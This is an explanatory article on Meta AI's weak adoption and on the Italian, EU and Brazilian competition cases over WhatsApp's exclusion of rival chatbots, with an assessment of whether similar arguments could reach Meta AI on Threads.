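Meta AI has been in front of people for years, but many have ignored it. EMARKETER's *Meta AI’s paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption* reports a survey in which nine in ten American internet users had heard of Meta AI but only 28.3% had tried it. The true share may be somewhat higher, since people can get an answer from the assistant in an Instagram search without realizing it. Even so, most people who knew about the assistant had apparently found no reason to use it.

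Putting an assistant in an app people already use seems to be a good way to get them to try it once. Whether they return depends more on how good its answers are and how much effort the alternative takes. To ask another assistant about a Threads post, the user has to move the post to another app, so Meta AI has a better chance of repeat use there than with general questions about homework or cooking.

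Regulators worry that this kind of advantage lets a company win customers with a weaker product. They have examined that concern in the case of WhatsApp.

### WhatsApp's rule against rival chatbots

Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke on WhatsApp (*EU accuses Meta of stifling competition*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The companies behind them used the WhatsApp Business Solution, which lets businesses exchange messages with customers through their own software.

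In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar AI companies from WhatsApp if an AI assistant was the main thing they offered. An airline could still use a chatbot to rebook passengers, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. The rule took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant there.

Italy's competition authority had already opened a case against Meta in July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp, on a theory known as tying. A company whose product dominates one market may break the law by attaching a second product to it, because the company can then gain customers for the second product without winning them on quality. Meta replied that it was giving Italians free access to AI in an app they already knew. The authority later added the rule against rivals to its case, and in December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the rule in Italy.

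The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its own investigation that month. Its case rests on Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, which bans companies from abusing a dominant position. The Commission's preliminary view, set out in *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026), was that Meta had broken the law by shutting out rivals, and that this could stop them from entering or growing in a young market.

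Meta changed the rule in March 2026 and let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). She said the Commission had to act before the investigation ended because companies could be forced out of the market in the meantime.

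Meta said it would appeal. It complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free while European businesses paid for it. The complaint has some merit, since OpenAI hardly needs a subsidy. But the order also protects small companies such as Luzia, and it restores terms that Meta itself had set.

The Commission's full decision, published in October 2026, rejected three of Meta's arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*: that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified excluding them, and that the fees gave them real access again. The first argument is awkward for Meta because Li told investors how valuable the company's distribution was a few weeks after the order. The two positions are compatible, since a place in WhatsApp could greatly help a chatbot without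 being essential, but together they make it harder for Meta to suggest that exclusion does its rivals little harm.

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened a case in January 2026 on much the same theory as the Commission's, that Meta was using its control of WhatsApp to favour its own assistant. CADE ordered Meta to suspend the rule during the investigation. Meta contested the order and argued that chatbots strained a system it had designed for customer service.

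None of the three cases, including CADE's, appears to have produced a final ruling by early December 2026. The Commission has taken over the Italian investigation, and its own now covers the whole European Economic Area, according to European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta’s antitrust breach*. The Commission's order lasts until it finishes the investigation or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine the company up to 10% of its annual revenue. No court appears to have ruled on Meta's appeal.

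### Whether the same arguments apply to Threads

A case about Threads would be much harder to bring. On WhatsApp, Meta let rival chatbots in and then shut them out, so the Commission could order it to restore its earlier terms. Meta appears never to have allowed outside chatbots into the Threads inbox. Even its own business agents, the chatbots that companies use to serve customers, were available only on WhatsApp and Messenger in July, with Instagram to follow.

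This difference matters under EU case law. A dominant company usually has to share something it built for its own use only if competitors cannot do without it. Courts are more willing to step in when the company has already opened its service to others, as Meta had with WhatsApp.

A regulator would also have to show that Meta is dominant in whatever market Threads belongs to. In much of Europe, people use WhatsApp to reach family, schools and tradespeople, and they cannot leave unless those contacts leave too. Hardly anyone depends on the Threads inbox in this way. It is less than two years old and open only to adults, and people who meet there can easily move to another app. For public posts, X has an audience of similar size, so overtaking it would not make Threads dominant.

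The Italian tying theory fits the facts on Threads better than the Commission's theory because it concerns the assistant's place in the app and does not require Meta to have removed a rival. Threads users get Meta AI with their inbox and cannot choose Gemini instead. But tying also requires dominance in the first product, so a regulator would probably have to treat Threads as part of Meta's group of apps. Someone who finds the same assistant on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads may never form the habit of using another, even if no single app would have that effect alone.

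Users can also easily take a Threads post to a rival assistant. Most posts are public, so a user can paste a link into ChatGPT, or usually a screenshot if ChatGPT cannot open the link. This takes perhaps half a minute. Avoiding that delay may be enough reason for users to bring many casual questions to Meta AI, but it is far from enough to shut competitors out. This assessment would change if Meta admitted other companies' assistants to the inbox and later removed them or charged them a prohibitive fee, as it did on WhatsApp.
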